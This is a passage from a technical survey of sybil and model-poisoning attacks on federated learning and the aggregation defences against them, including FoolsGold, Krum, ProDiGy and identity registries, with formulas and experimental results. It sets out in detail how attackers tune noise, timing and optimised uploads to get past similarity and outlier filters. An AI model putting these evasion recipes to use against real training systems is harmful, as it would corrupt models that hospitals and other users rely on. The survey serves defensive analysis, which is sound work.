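For larger groups, Fung and colleagues suggest several perpendicular noise vectors, each with its negative. The noise still cancels, but two sybils from different pairs have perpendicular noise, so their cosine is no lower than with independent noise. Sybils can do slightly better by drawing independent noise for every account and subtracting the group's average from each. Any two of the $m$ uploads then have the cosine

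$$\frac{A^2 - Z^2/(m-1)}{A^2 + Z^2}$$

With five sybils and a similarity cut-off of 0.5, each sybil must add noise of norm $0.82A$. As the group grows, the required norm approaches $A$, the same as with independent noise, and the only remaining advantage of coordinating the noise is that it cancels in the average.

Cancellation also requires the server to include every member of the group with equal weight. If the server samples a tenth of all clients in each round, both members of a pair take part in only 1% of rounds, while just one takes part in 18%. When a sybil is sampled without its partner, the similarity check has no matching upload to find, but the sybil's noise stays in the average. Zero-sum noise therefore works best when every client takes part in every round.

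### The growth in norm

The extra length doesn't affect a cosine check, but it can push an upload over a limit on norms. Suppose honest updates have norms of about $A$ and the server rejects uploads with norms above $1.3A$. To get under a cosine cut-off of 0.3, a zero-sum pair needs norms of $1.24A$, which is within the limit, while sybils with independent noise need $1.83A$, which exceeds it. Sybils can always shrink their uploads to fit, but this also shrinks $a$.

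The two limits together put a ceiling on what any group can achieve. If no upload has a norm above $N$ and no two have a cosine above $c$ (with $c$ at least 0), then

$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_i \Delta_i \Bigr\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} \Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j \;\le\; N^2\bigl(m + m(m-1)c\bigr)$$

This holds for any perturbation, not only noise. Sybils that subtract their average noise, as above, can reach the ceiling exactly. The table shows the longest combined push a group can give the model, in multiples of $N$.

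| Sybils | No cosine limit | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 14.5 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 71 | 33 |

The combined influence of a large group of sybils approaches $\sqrt{c}$ times its full value, where $c$ is the similarity cut-off. A cut-off of 0.1 removes about two-thirds of the influence of 100 sybils, but the adversary can recover it by opening roughly three times as many accounts. A cut-off this low is also practical only when honest updates are close to perpendicular to one another.

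### Why noise has to persist

A server that compares update histories defeats fresh noise, because noise that a sybil draws anew in each round partly cancels in the sum, just as batch noise does. After $T$ rounds, the cosine between two sybils' histories is

$$\frac{A^2}{A^2 + Z^2/T}$$

Two sybils with $Z = 3A$ have a cosine of 0.1 in a single round, but the cosine between their histories rises to 0.5 after nine rounds and 0.9 after 81. To keep it at or below 0.1 for 81 rounds with fresh noise, they would need $Z = 27A$, and a norm check would immediately detect uploads that long. Zero-sum noise has the same weakness if it changes between rounds. If two sybils swap the signs of their noise every round, each one's noise cancels over two rounds, so their histories are identical after every second round.

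A sybil can keep its noise from averaging out by adding the same noise every round. After $T$ rounds its history is $T(a + \zeta_i)$, so its cosine similarity with other sybils' histories stays the same as in the first round. Persistent noise imitates the part of an honest client's update that comes from its own data, which also does not average out.

Noise that accumulates in a sybil's update history also accumulates in the model. If the sybils' persistent noise is independent, the part that remains after averaging pushes the model in the same meaningless direction every round, so its effect grows as fast as the attack's. If the sybils coordinate their noise to sum to zero, it cancels in the average and doesn't accumulate in the model. Coordination therefore matters more against checks that compare histories than against checks that compare single rounds.

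Repeating $\zeta$ also makes a sybil's updates nearly the same every time, while an honest client's updates vary more because it trains on different batches. A server could find such accounts by comparing each client's updates with its earlier ones. To pass that check too, the sybil would have to add fresh noise on top of the persistent noise, which would further increase the norm of its uploads.

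### Comparing only the parameters that matter

To counter zero-sum noise, Fung and colleagues compare only *indicative* parameters, the ones that FoolsGold rates as most important, and ignore any noise on the rest. They tested this on MNIST with two sybils, varying the share of parameters compared from 100% to 0.1%, or about eight parameters.

| Parameters compared | Outcome |
|---|---|
| All | The attack succeeded |
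| Fewer than 10% | The attack success rate was close to 0 |
| About 1% | Accuracy began to suffer |

When FoolsGold compared very few parameters, honest clients also looked like sybils, and it reduced their weights. Its other option, weighting every parameter by its size, did about as well as the best choice of what share of parameters to keep, for both attack success and accuracy.

Selection also forces an attacker who spreads noise evenly to add more of it. If a tenth of the parameters carry nearly all of $a$, comparing only those keeps the attack's norm at about $A$ but reduces the noise's norm from $Z$ to $Z/\sqrt{10}$. A zero-sum pair that needed noise of norm $0.23A$ to fall below a cut-off of 0.9 now needs $0.73A$.

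However, sybils can put their noise on the indicative parameters instead, since every client receives the global model and can see which parameters are large. On MNIST, a tenth of the parameters is still 784 coordinates, which leaves many directions perpendicular to $a$. Zero-sum noise also cancels on important parameters as well as irrelevant ones. Fung and colleagues report no test of this variant. It is risky for the adversary, because if the server excludes one of the two sybils or reduces its weight, the leftover noise disturbs parameters that affect predictions, and users may notice.

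### Poisoning only while similarity is low

Sybils can also leave the poisoned updates unchanged and choose when to send them. The adversary knows every upload its accounts have sent, so it can calculate the same cosines between their histories as the server does. In Fung and colleagues' adaptive attack, each sybil calculates its cosines with the other sybils before every round. If the highest is above a limit $M$, it sends only noise; otherwise it sends the poisoned update.

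A low $M$ makes the sybils harder to detect, but they poison fewer rounds. A sybil that poisons a quarter of the rounds has a quarter of the influence, so the adversary needs four of them to match one honest client with opposing data. Fung and colleagues measured this trade-off with two sybils on MNIST, using the version of FoolsGold that weights parameters by size. With $M$ above 0.27, FoolsGold detected and removed every attack. With $M = 0.01$, the attack went undetected but needed at least ten sybils per opposing honest client. Under plain averaging, the adversary only has to outnumber those clients.

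FoolsGold's formula leaves a client at full weight up to a similarity of 0.38, so the limit of 0.27 is lower than one might expect. This may be because a sybil checks its similarity before sending its next poisoned update, which can then raise that similarity well past $M$, especially early in training when histories are short.

An adversary also has to guess how many sybils it needs, since it does not know how many honest clients hold opposing data. If it uses too few, the attack goes unnoticed but fails. Fung and colleagues concede that an adversary with enough sybils and a low enough limit can subvert FoolsGold on the datasets they studied.

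Waiting sacrifices more of the attack's push than zero-sum noise does. By the ceiling formula, two accounts with perpendicular uploads still deliver 71% of their full push in every round. The adaptive attack is more useful when the server's choice of parameters removes most of the noise, or when the sybils cannot rely on the server including them all in the same round.

### Near-copies that support each other

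Some attacks need their uploads to be similar and add variation only to avoid an obvious match. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, exploit Krum's preference for uploads with close neighbours. Their attacker controls 20 of 100 clients and wants Krum to select one particular harmful upload. It builds this upload as

$$w' = w_t - \lambda s$$

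where every entry of $s$ is +1 or −1, depending on whether honest training would raise or lower that parameter. The attacker starts with the largest $\lambda$ that could possibly work and halves it until Krum would select $w'$. If it cannot see honest uploads, it estimates $s$ from what its own 20 clients would have sent after honest training, and uses those uploads to simulate Krum.

The other 19 clients send uploads within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $w'$. In this setup, Krum scores each upload by its distance to its 78 nearest neighbours. Those 19 uploads count among the neighbours of $w'$, so $w'$ needs to be close to only 59 honest uploads. Fang and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and explain that $\varepsilon = 0$ would make the uploads identical and easy to detect.

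| Error rate of the final model under Krum | No attack | Attacker sees only its own clients |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single-layer model | 14% | 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deep network | 16% | 90% |
| Tissue images from cancer patients, deep network | 29% | 73% |

Any two of these uploads lie at most 0.02 apart. Their small differences defeat a comparison of hashes, but a Euclidean cut-off above 0.02 would still flag them. Fang and colleagues also tried other values of $\varepsilon$ and found that a wide range worked. They found that smaller values raised the error rate more, because the supporters' distances count towards Krum's score.

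Suppose every pair of honest uploads lies at distance $D$, and the server flags pairs closer than $0.6D$. This near-duplicate check would reduce the attacker's reach, measured from the centre of the honest uploads, by about 7%. To pass the check, the 19 supporters move to $0.6D$ from the harmful upload $w'$ in perpendicular directions, which puts them $0.85D$ from each other. They now add $19 \times 0.36D^2 = 6.8D^2$ to the Krum score of $w'$. An honest upload scores $78D^2$, so for $w'$ to match it, the 59 honest neighbours can contribute at most $71.2D^2$, instead of the $78D^2$ allowed if the supporters were exact copies. The harmful upload can then lie up to $1.10D$ from each honest neighbour, compared with $1.15D$ with exact copies. The reduction is small because Krum adds up squared distances to all 78 neighbours, and only 19 of those distances have changed.

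*Bypassing Krum* (2026) presents a recent attack of this type, a backdoor attack called Krum-Proxy. It optimises the position of harmful updates relative to the other updates so that Krum accepts the harmful ones.

### Noise that clients add for privacy

When clients use local differential privacy, every honest upload contains noise, and sybils can add noise under the same rules. If the rules call for noise with three times the norm of $a$, the noisy copies of $a$ have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, even if the sybils do nothing else to hide them. Each client is expected to draw its own noise, so the server has no grounds to reject the uploads for differing.

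*Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies sybils that abuse the noise added for differential privacy to slow training or stop it from converging. Against Krum, all sybils send the same upload with the same noise, so the distance between them is zero, and they adjust the noise level until their distance from honest uploads looks normal. This is easier to catch than Fang and colleagues' version. Comparing hashes is enough, because two honest clients would practically never draw identical noise.

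Jiang and colleagues describe an attack on plain averaging in which the sybils' noise, unlike zero-sum noise, adds up instead of cancelling. Honest clients add noise from a Laplace distribution symmetric around zero, whereas the sybils all draw from its positive half or all from its negative half. This also makes the sybils' uploads more similar to each other. If the distribution has scale $b$, each entry of the one-sided noise has mean $b$ and mean square $2b^2$, so two of these noise vectors have a cosine of about 0.5, compared with 0 for honest clients' noise. A cosine check with a cut-off of 0.3 would therefore find these sybils easily if the noise dominates the uploads.

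### Uploads trained to look different

In a backdoor attack, variation can come from training instead of added noise. Lyu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning with Cerberus*, tune the mark on the poisoned images or records together with the harmful uploads. Each compromised client trains its model $h_i$ on its clean data and on marked data with the attacker's label. The attack adds two penalties to the usual loss:

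$$\alpha \sum_i \lVert h_i - h_i^{\text{clean}} \rVert + \beta \sum_{i,j} \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

Here $h_i^{\text{clean}}$ is the model the client would have sent without the attack. The $\alpha$ term keeps uploads close to honest ones, which helps them pass outlier filters, and the $\beta$ term discourages similarity between compromised clients, which is meant to defeat FoolsGold. The adversary also adjusts the mark, within a set distance of the original, so that the model learns to respond to it with smaller parameter changes.

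The table shows the attack success rate against FoolsGold with up to four compromised clients per round. LOAN is a dataset of credit-risk records.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | LOAN |
|---|---|---|
| Every client uses the same fixed mark | 72.73% | 0% |
| Each client uses a different part of the mark | 0.44% | 0.85% |
| Cerberus | 91.48% | 99.97% |

The LOAN results are clearer evidence of evasion than the CIFAR-100 results, because on CIFAR-100 FoolsGold let most of the attack through even when all clients used the same mark. Splitting a mark between clients also makes their uploads differ, but splitting nearly always failed on these two datasets.

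Lyu and colleagues found that the attack's success rate on LOAN fell from 99.97% to 99.96% when they removed the penalty on similarity, and to 0% when they instead removed the tuning of the mark. On Fashion-MNIST the attack reached 99.55% even without tuning, so the benefit of tuning depends on the task.

The published formula suggests why the similarity penalty had so little effect. It takes cosines between full models, which hardly vary. In the earlier example, with a global model of norm 100 and updates of norm 1, the cosines could vary by at most 0.0002. Lyu and colleagues weighted the penalty by $\beta = 0.0001$, so with four clients, which form six pairs, it could change the loss by only about 0.0000001. FoolsGold instead compares updates, whose cosines can differ widely.

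Ordinary variation in the clients' data probably got the uploads past FoolsGold. If the model needs little change to learn the mark, the harmful part of each update is short, and most of the update comes from training on the client's own clean data. In the notation above, tuning the mark lowers $A$, and honest training supplies $Z$. Honest training continues to mask the harmful part in later rounds because each client's data stay the same.

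### Equal scores for different parameters

A cosine or a distance reduces millions of differences to one number, so very different uploads can receive the same score. For example, two uploads that both have a cosine of 0.9 with a reference model can have a cosine as low as 0.62 with each other. If both have a cosine of 0.5 with the reference, their cosine with each other can be as low as −0.5, which means they point in partly opposite directions. In *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, Wang, Hu and Zou (2023) present an attack called Faker that exploits this weakness.

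Faker multiplies the parameters of the attacker's honestly trained model by positive numbers, chosen to change the parameters as much as possible while keeping the score within the range the server accepts. The attacker needs to know which defence the server uses, but not the other clients' uploads. To save time, Wang and colleagues divide the parameters into two groups, usually one layer and everything else, and use a shared multiplier for the layer.

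Suppose one layer holds 1% of a model's squared norm and the attacker multiplies that layer by five. The cosine similarity to the original model is still 0.93, and the norm has grown by only 11%, but the layer may no longer work.

Wang and colleagues extended Faker to sybils and tested it against FoolsGold. Twenty of the 100 clients were malicious, and each client held data from five of the ten classes. Faker succeeded in every round, while the attack Fung and colleagues used never did.

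| Error rate with FoolsGold | No attack | Fung and colleagues' attack | Faker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 10% | 63% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18% | 18% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52% | 52% | 90% |

With ten classes, an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing. The error rates somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because Faker is designed to degrade the whole model, while an attack that mislabels one class changes the overall error by only a few percentage points even when it works.

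It is also unclear how well Faker would do against a server that compares updates, because Wang and colleagues describe similarity in terms of full models. If the model in the example above has norm 100, the multiplied layer grows from norm 10 to norm 50, so the attacker's update has norm of about 40, where an honest one might have norm 1. This change has little effect on the cosine between full models, but it is obvious once the server subtracts the global model. The changes in their experiments seem to have been large. After several rounds, the attack had moved two randomly chosen parameters of the global model by more than 1, although such parameters are usually much smaller than 1.

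One proposed defense is for the server to compare a random selection of parameters, drawn after all the uploads have arrived. Fung and colleagues suggested this for FoolsGold. Wang and colleagues report that it resists the Faker attack, whose multipliers produce an acceptable score for the model as a whole. An upload that only just meets the limit over all parameters will miss it on many random selections, so the attacker has to leave a margin.

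Random selection also exposes sybils that differ in only a few parameters. If two copies differ in a single irrelevant weight, comparing a random half of the parameters misses that weight half of the time, and the uploads then appear identical. But random selection does not help against noise that covers all parameters evenly. If the attack is also spread evenly, selecting a tenth of the parameters reduces $A^2$ and $Z^2$ by the same factor, so the cosine stays about the same.

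## Combining duplicate checks with outlier filters and identity checks

A duplicate check catches sybils whose uploads are nearly identical. If sybils spread their uploads out enough to pass it, those uploads may be too far from everyone else's to pass an outlier filter. Sybils can still pass both checks if their uploads are only slightly closer together than honest ones are.

### How wide the gap is

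In one example, ten honest clients send updates that each differ from the honest clients' centre by a vector of length $e$. Five sybils share a target at distance $b$ from that centre, and each adds independent noise of norm $Z$. If the honest clients' differences, the sybils' noise and the offset from the centre to the target are all perpendicular to one another, the squared distance is $2e^2$ between two honest clients, $2Z^2$ between two sybils, and $b^2 + Z^2 + e^2$ between a sybil and an honest client.

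Suppose the server uses Krum, which adopts the upload closest to its nearest neighbours, and correctly allows for five attackers. Krum then adds up squared distances to the eight nearest uploads. An honest client scores $16e^2$. A sybil scores $8Z^2$ for its four partners plus $4(b^2 + Z^2 + e^2)$ for four honest clients, so Krum adopts a sybil's upload if

$$b^2 < 3(e^2 - Z^2)$$

The table adds a duplicate check that flags pairs closer than 60% of the honest distance.

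| Noise norm $Z$ | Duplicate check | Largest $b$ that gets past Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fails | $1.73e$ |
| $0.3e$ | fails | $1.65e$ |
| $0.6e$ | just passes | $1.39e$ |
| $0.8e$ | passes | $1.04e$ |
| $e$ | passes | 0 |

The duplicate check reduces the sybils' reach by 20%, from $1.73e$ to $1.39e$, which is still further from the centre than a typical honest client at distance $e$. To reduce the reach to $e$, the server would have to raise the duplicate threshold to the typical distance between two honest clients, which would flag about half of all honest pairs.

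The factor of 3 depends on the number of sybils. With two sybils, the factor falls to 1.29 and the reach falls to $0.91e$. With seven, they rise to 7 and $2.1e$. The gap also grows in proportion to $e$, so it is widest when clients' data differ most.

### Ten simulated hospitals

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested both kinds of defence on the same task. They used MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Their model, a small neural network with 4,225 parameters, used seven facts about each admission, such as the patient's age and the number of diagnoses. Of the 546,028 admissions in the data, 2.16% ended in death.

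The admissions were divided unevenly among ten simulated hospitals. In one of the random splits, the hospitals' death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5% and their admissions from 8,653 to 105,576. All ten hospitals took part in each of 50 rounds. From round 10, a group of 2, 5, 10 or 15 sybils joined them, making up between 17% and 60% of the participants. Each sybil claimed to hold as many examples as the average hospital.

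Results are given as AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would give 0.5. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 0.874 and FoolsGold reached 0.889.

**Identical sybils.** In the first attack, every sybil uploaded the same random numbers as its model. Plain averaging fell to 0.826 with two sybils and 0.568 with five. The median reached 0.892 with five, but the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all failed with ten or more, even though Tertulino and colleagues configured these rules with the true number of sybils as far as each rule allows. Clipping every update to the round's median norm worked with up to ten sybils (0.880) but failed with 15 (0.435), when the median norm belonged to a sybil. FoolsGold reached 0.888 for every number of sybils, even when they were a 60% majority,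 because it gave them all a weight of 0 from the first round of the attack.

**Sybils with noise.** In the second attack, each sybil added its own noise to the shared random vector $v$ and sent $v + \sigma\varepsilon_s$, where every entry of $v$ and $\varepsilon_s$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The expected cosine similarity between two sybils' vectors is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$ and only five sybils, FoolsGold's AUC fell to 0.464. The table shows the results with ten sybils.

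| | $\sigma = 0$ | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between sybils' vectors | 1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.792 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.897 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.893 | failed |

An adversary who knows which rule the server uses can choose noise that defeats it. Krum fails when the copies have no added noise, FoolsGold fails when the noise is as large as the shared vector, and the median fails at noise levels in between, where the other two work.

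A little noise was enough to stop the attack on Krum, evidently because it left the sybils farther apart than the hospitals' uploads. The random vector has a norm of about $\sqrt{4{,}225} = 65$, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a norm of about 6.5 and puts the sybils about 9.2 apart. With ten sybils, Krum scores each upload mostly by its distances to the nine others in its own group, so it picks from the tighter group.

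This also means the experiment never tested sybils that could get past both FoolsGold and Krum. To get past FoolsGold, the noise has to be about as long as the shared vector, and to get past Krum, it has to be smaller than the spread of honest updates. Sybils could meet both conditions only with a much shorter shared vector than the one in the experiment, which Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge was far larger than honest updates.

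In the third attack, the sybils looked more like real hospitals. Each trained on 5,000 records from a hospital's training data, with the labels reversed so that deaths counted as survivals and vice versa.

| Rule | 5 sybils | 10 sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
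| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |

An AUC of 0.113 is worse than random guessing. The model had learned the task but ranked the patients backwards, so reversing its predictions would give an AUC of 0.887. The sybils' shared goal made their updates similar, and FoolsGold never gave them more than 4% of the total weight. The sybils added no noise, so the test does not show whether FoolsGold would detect label-flippers that disguise their similarity.

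The failures are too large to be chance, but small differences between the rules are unreliable because each result averages only three to five runs. The five runs of FoolsGold with $\sigma = 1$ and five sybils had a standard deviation of 0.158. The network is tiny, with only 4,225 parameters, and all the records come from one hospital system, so the simulated hospitals may be more alike than real ones.

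Tertulino and colleagues left out FoolsGold's optional weighting of parameters by importance. That probably made little difference to the random-vector attacks. The shared vector and the noise both covered all parameters evenly, so a cosine similarity of 0.5 would stay at about 0.5 after weighting.

### How FoolsGold can favour the sybils

FoolsGold gave the noisy sybils all the weight and the hospitals none. To see how this can happen, suppose that any two sybils have a cosine similarity of 0.5, any two honest clients have 0.9, and a sybil and an honest client have 0.

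| Step | Each sybil | Each honest client |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After pardoning | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Provisional weight | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| After rescaling | 1 | 0.2 |
| After the logit step, before clipping | infinite | −0.89 |
| Final weight | 1 | 0 |

Pardoning changes nothing, because it only reduces similarities between clients with different highest cosines, and here those similarities are already 0. Rescaling then gives the sybils the most trust because they are the least alike. If the sybils' highest cosine is 0.5, honest clients start to lose weight when theirs passes 0.69 and have none left above 0.81. Group size makes no difference, so two sybils could displace a hundred honest clients.

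In the hospital experiment, five noisy sybils gradually took over, going from about a third of the total weight in round 10 to all of it by round 26. Feedback may have helped them. As the sybils pull the global model towards their random vector, every hospital pulls it back in roughly the same direction, so the hospitals' updates become more alike. The sybils' updates point from the global model to five different places around that vector. If the model reaches the average of those places, the sybils' updates have a cosine of −0.25 with each other.

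### The order of the two rules

Tertulino and colleagues tested FoolsGold and Krum separately, and at least one of them withstood the attack at every noise level. Combining them might therefore help, but the two rules can exclude opposite groups. At $\sigma = 1$, FoolsGold gives the hospitals no weight and Krum rejects the sybils, so a server that keeps only uploads approved by both would have none to average.

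Running the outlier filter first can avoid this. With five noisy sybils, a Multi-Krum filter that removes the five worst uploads would remove all of them. If the server then computes FoolsGold's weights from the remaining uploads, it compares hospitals only with each other. If they are all about equally similar, rescaling restores them all to full weight.

This stops working when there are as many sybils as hospitals. With 20 participants, Krum can tolerate at most eight attackers, so two of the ten noisy sybils would survive the filter. With the cosine similarities from the example above, FoolsGold would then give all the weight to these two.

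### FoolsGold with Multi-Krum

Fung and colleagues added Multi-Krum to FoolsGold because FoolsGold is weak against a single attacker. They set $f = 1$ so that Multi-Krum would remove one upload per round. They tested the combination on MNIST against five sybils and, at the same time, a separate attacker who uploaded the vector from the current model to the poisoned one.

The combination stopped both attacks, while FoolsGold alone missed the single attacker and Multi-Krum alone did not stop the sybils. The two rules did not interfere with each other in this test. Keeping $f$ at 1 also limits Multi-Krum to removing at most one honest client per round on non-IID data.

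The test gave FoolsGold and Multi-Krum the kinds of attacker they handle best. FoolsGold faced sybils that resembled each other, and Multi-Krum faced a single attacker that made no attempt to stay close to honest updates. Sybils that add enough noise to escape FoolsGold act like several single attackers, and Multi-Krum with $f = 1$ removes only one of them. The server could raise $f$, but it would then have to guess the number of attackers, which FoolsGold was meant to make unnecessary.

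### Scoring proximity and dissimilarity together

The ProDiGy rule, from *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025), combines an outlier filter and a duplicate check in one score. A client's score rises if it is close to the other clients in general, but falls if its nearest neighbours are suspiciously similar. The server must know $N$, the number of clients, and $f$, the number of attackers.

For each client $k$, the server sorts the squared distances to all the other updates, so that $\delta_{k,1}$ belongs to the nearest. The *proximity score* is

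$$s_p(k) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=f}^{N-f-1} \delta_{k,i}}$$

The sum skips the $f$ furthest updates, as many outlier filters do. It also skips the $f-1$ nearest, so $f$ attackers can't gain an advantage by sending similar uploads, as they could under Krum.

The *dissimilarity score* looks at the neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}_f(k)$, which contains client $k$ and its $f-1$ nearest neighbours:

$$s_d(k) = \frac{\sigma(\mathcal{N}_f(k))}{\lVert \mu(\mathcal{N}_f(k)) \rVert}$$

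Here $\mu$ is the average of those $f$ updates and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the square root of their mean squared distance from the average. If all $f$ attackers send the same update, $\sigma$ is 0 and so is their score. The server multiplies the two scores, sets the $f$ lowest products to 0, and uses the rest as weights in an average.

In the one-parameter example from the opening section, five honest clients send 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and two sybils both send 34. ProDiGy removes both sybils because their neighbourhoods have no spread. The result is between 14.7 and 17.1, depending on how the server chooses between equally near neighbours. The honest average is 20, while Krum gave 34 and the plain mean gave 24.

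ProDiGy's result is too low because the honest clients at 30 and 40 are close to the sybils. These two clients' neighbourhoods also look suspiciously uniform, so together they keep only 18% to 28% of the weight instead of 40%. Attackers who can see honest uploads could exploit this: if $f-1$ of them copy an honest client's upload exactly, that client's score also falls to 0 and the server discards its upload.

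Ergisi and colleagues tested ProDiGy on image classification. The table shows accuracy on strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data when three of ten clients are attackers and clients take ten local steps per round. In the Krum column, the server mixes each update with its nearest neighbours before applying Krum, which usually makes outlier filters more robust.

| Attack | Plain mean | Krum with mixing | ProDiGy |
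|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.25% | 74.05% | 74.72% |
| Honest average, slightly shifted | 14.48% | 14.06% | 66.14% |
| Honest average, reversed and shrunk | 68.17% | 54.03% | 68.30% |
| Honest average, reversed and enlarged | 10.00% | 68.27% | 68.11% |
| Training on false labels | 58.83% | 57.78% | 62.69% |
| Each attacker reverses its own update | 10.00% | 67.84% | 61.46% |

The shifted average is the same kind of attack that Wan and colleagues used against their sybil test. On non-IID data, it defeated almost every rule other than ProDiGy that Ergisi and colleagues tried. With 30 attackers among 100 clients on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, ProDiGy reached 87.54% accuracy against this attack, while Krum with mixing reached 4.03%.

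In the first three attacks, the formula contains nothing that varies between attackers, so they all send exactly the same vector and ProDiGy gives them a weight of 0 by construction. Comparing hashes would have found the same uploads without knowing $f$, so these results are less impressive than they look. Testing noisy copies would show whether the combined score narrows the gap, but Ergisi and colleagues did not do this.

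ProDiGy does worst when each attacker reverses its own update. With six attackers among 20 clients, accuracy fell to 36.86%, compared with 46.00% for Krum with mixing. These attackers hold different data, so their uploads differ and the dissimilarity score does not penalise them. The proximity score also helps little, because on non-IID data a reversed update can be closer to an honest update than another honest update is. When clients smoothed their updates over several rounds, the plain mean resisted this attack better than ProDiGy did.

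### Attackers who optimise against the filter

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoor attackers who know the server's rule and see all honest updates before sending their own. These attackers search for the most harmful upload that the filter would accept, as Fang and colleagues' attacker does against Krum.

On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, this approach defeated every filter tested. Krum failed against a single malicious client, which reached an attack success rate of 97.34%. FLAME, which groups clients by cosine similarity, limits the size of updates and adds noise, failed against two. Multi-Metrics, which combines two distances with cosine similarity, failed against four. Measuring similarity in several ways thus raised the number of malicious clients needed but did not prevent the attack.

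A duplicate check would not have helped against the single client that beat Krum, because there was no second upload to compare. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that combining FoolsGold with Krum offers no more protection than Krum alone, although they did not test the combination. Their argument is weaker for the combination of FoolsGold and Multi-Krum that Fung and colleagues tested, because Multi-Krum averages each accepted upload with the others, whereas Krum uses the one upload it accepts as the server's entire update.

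According to Fenaux and colleagues, these failures occur because filters stop harmful updates that are far from the honest average but let through those that are close enough. The researchers therefore add a second stage to remove weak backdoors after the updates are averaged. The server briefly retrains the global model on 2,000 images known to be clean, about 4% of all the training data.

| Filter | Clients needed to defeat it alone | Clients needed with retraining | Attack success with retraining | Accuracy with retraining |
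|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.87% | 76.03% |
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.66% | 74.86% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.51% | 79.56% |

In this evaluation, an attack counts as defeated if its success rate stays below 50%, so a backdoor that works on a third of marked images counts as stopped. The defended model's accuracy was a few points lower than the undefended model's, which was roughly 84%. Retraining after median-of-means, another averaging rule, still failed against two attackers, so the choice of filter also mattered.

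These tests include at most eight malicious clients out of 20, so they don't show how the method performs against a sybil majority. The method also needs clean data at the server. A company could collect a few thousand images, but hospitals often use federated learning because no one is allowed to collect such a dataset.

### Checking who may take part

All these rules judge uploads by their content, which the adversary controls. An identity check instead limits who can send uploads at all. This is practical for hospitals because public authorities already license them. In the system that Tertulino and colleagues built, admission works as follows:

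1. A trusted authority, such as a licensing board, checks a hospital's documents and signs a digital credential for its account.
2. A registry records which accounts hold valid credentials. It runs as a program on a blockchain, so no single hospital or server operator controls it.
3. In each round, the hospital trains and sends the SHA-256 hash of its upload to the registry. The registry rejects hashes from accounts without a credential and from accounts whose credential has expired or been revoked.
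4. The hospital sends the upload itself to the server, which includes it in the average only if it matches the recorded hash.

The training experiments used a simpler version, in which the authority adds approved accounts to a list. The registry rejected all 15,785 hashes that sybils submitted. With the identity check and plain averaging, the AUC was 0.873 for every number of sybils and every kind of upload, almost the same as without an attack. By design, the server never averages a sybil's upload, so this result mainly confirms that the software works.

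Combining the identity check with the median gave 0.893 with 5, 10 and 15 sybils, although the median alone had collapsed with 10. This was 0.02 higher than plain averaging because plain averaging drifted to worse models late in training in some runs, even when nobody attacked, and not because the median gave better protection against sybils.

The guarantee fails if the authority gives credentials to fictitious hospitals or if someone steals its signing key, because sybils can then join again. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold on the opposite assumption, that an adversary could get past any account verification by creating malicious accounts or taking over honest ones. That assumption is reasonable for an app that anyone can install, but less so for a consortium of a dozen hospitals that know each other.

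The blockchain is optional. Tertulino and colleagues point out that ordinary digital certificates, checked by the server, would exclude sybils just as well and cost almost nothing. A blockchain lets every member verify which uploads the registry admitted, which matters if the hospitals do not trust the server's operator. Submitting a hash added about 1% to the training time on a local test machine. Tertulino and colleagues estimate the fees for a ten-hospital round at about $28 on the main Ethereum network and $0.14 on Arbitrum, a cheaper network built on Ethereum.

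Any member could also use the recorded hashes to spot an exact copy of another hospital's upload, or of the global model, without seeing the parameters.

### Hospitals that hold a credential

An identity check cannot stop a licensed hospital from sending harmful uploads. Tertulino and colleagues tested this by having the one or two largest hospitals reverse the labels in their own training data from round 10 onward. The table gives the average of three runs.

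| Rule | One malicious hospital | Two malicious hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check and plain average | 0.746 | 0.411 |
| Identity check and median | 0.894 | 0.893 |

Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Plain averaging ended at 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480 with one malicious hospital, and at 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204 with two. Plain averaging gives the largest hospitals the most weight, while the median ignores size, and one or two malicious hospitals are a clear minority among ten.

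Tertulino and colleagues therefore recommend an identity check followed by an outlier filter such as the median. The filter works only if the adversary has no majority, and the identity check keeps the adversary from creating one. They did not test hospitals that cooperate on a targeted attack, or hospitals that choose their uploads to get past the median, as Fenaux and colleagues' attackers do with other filters.

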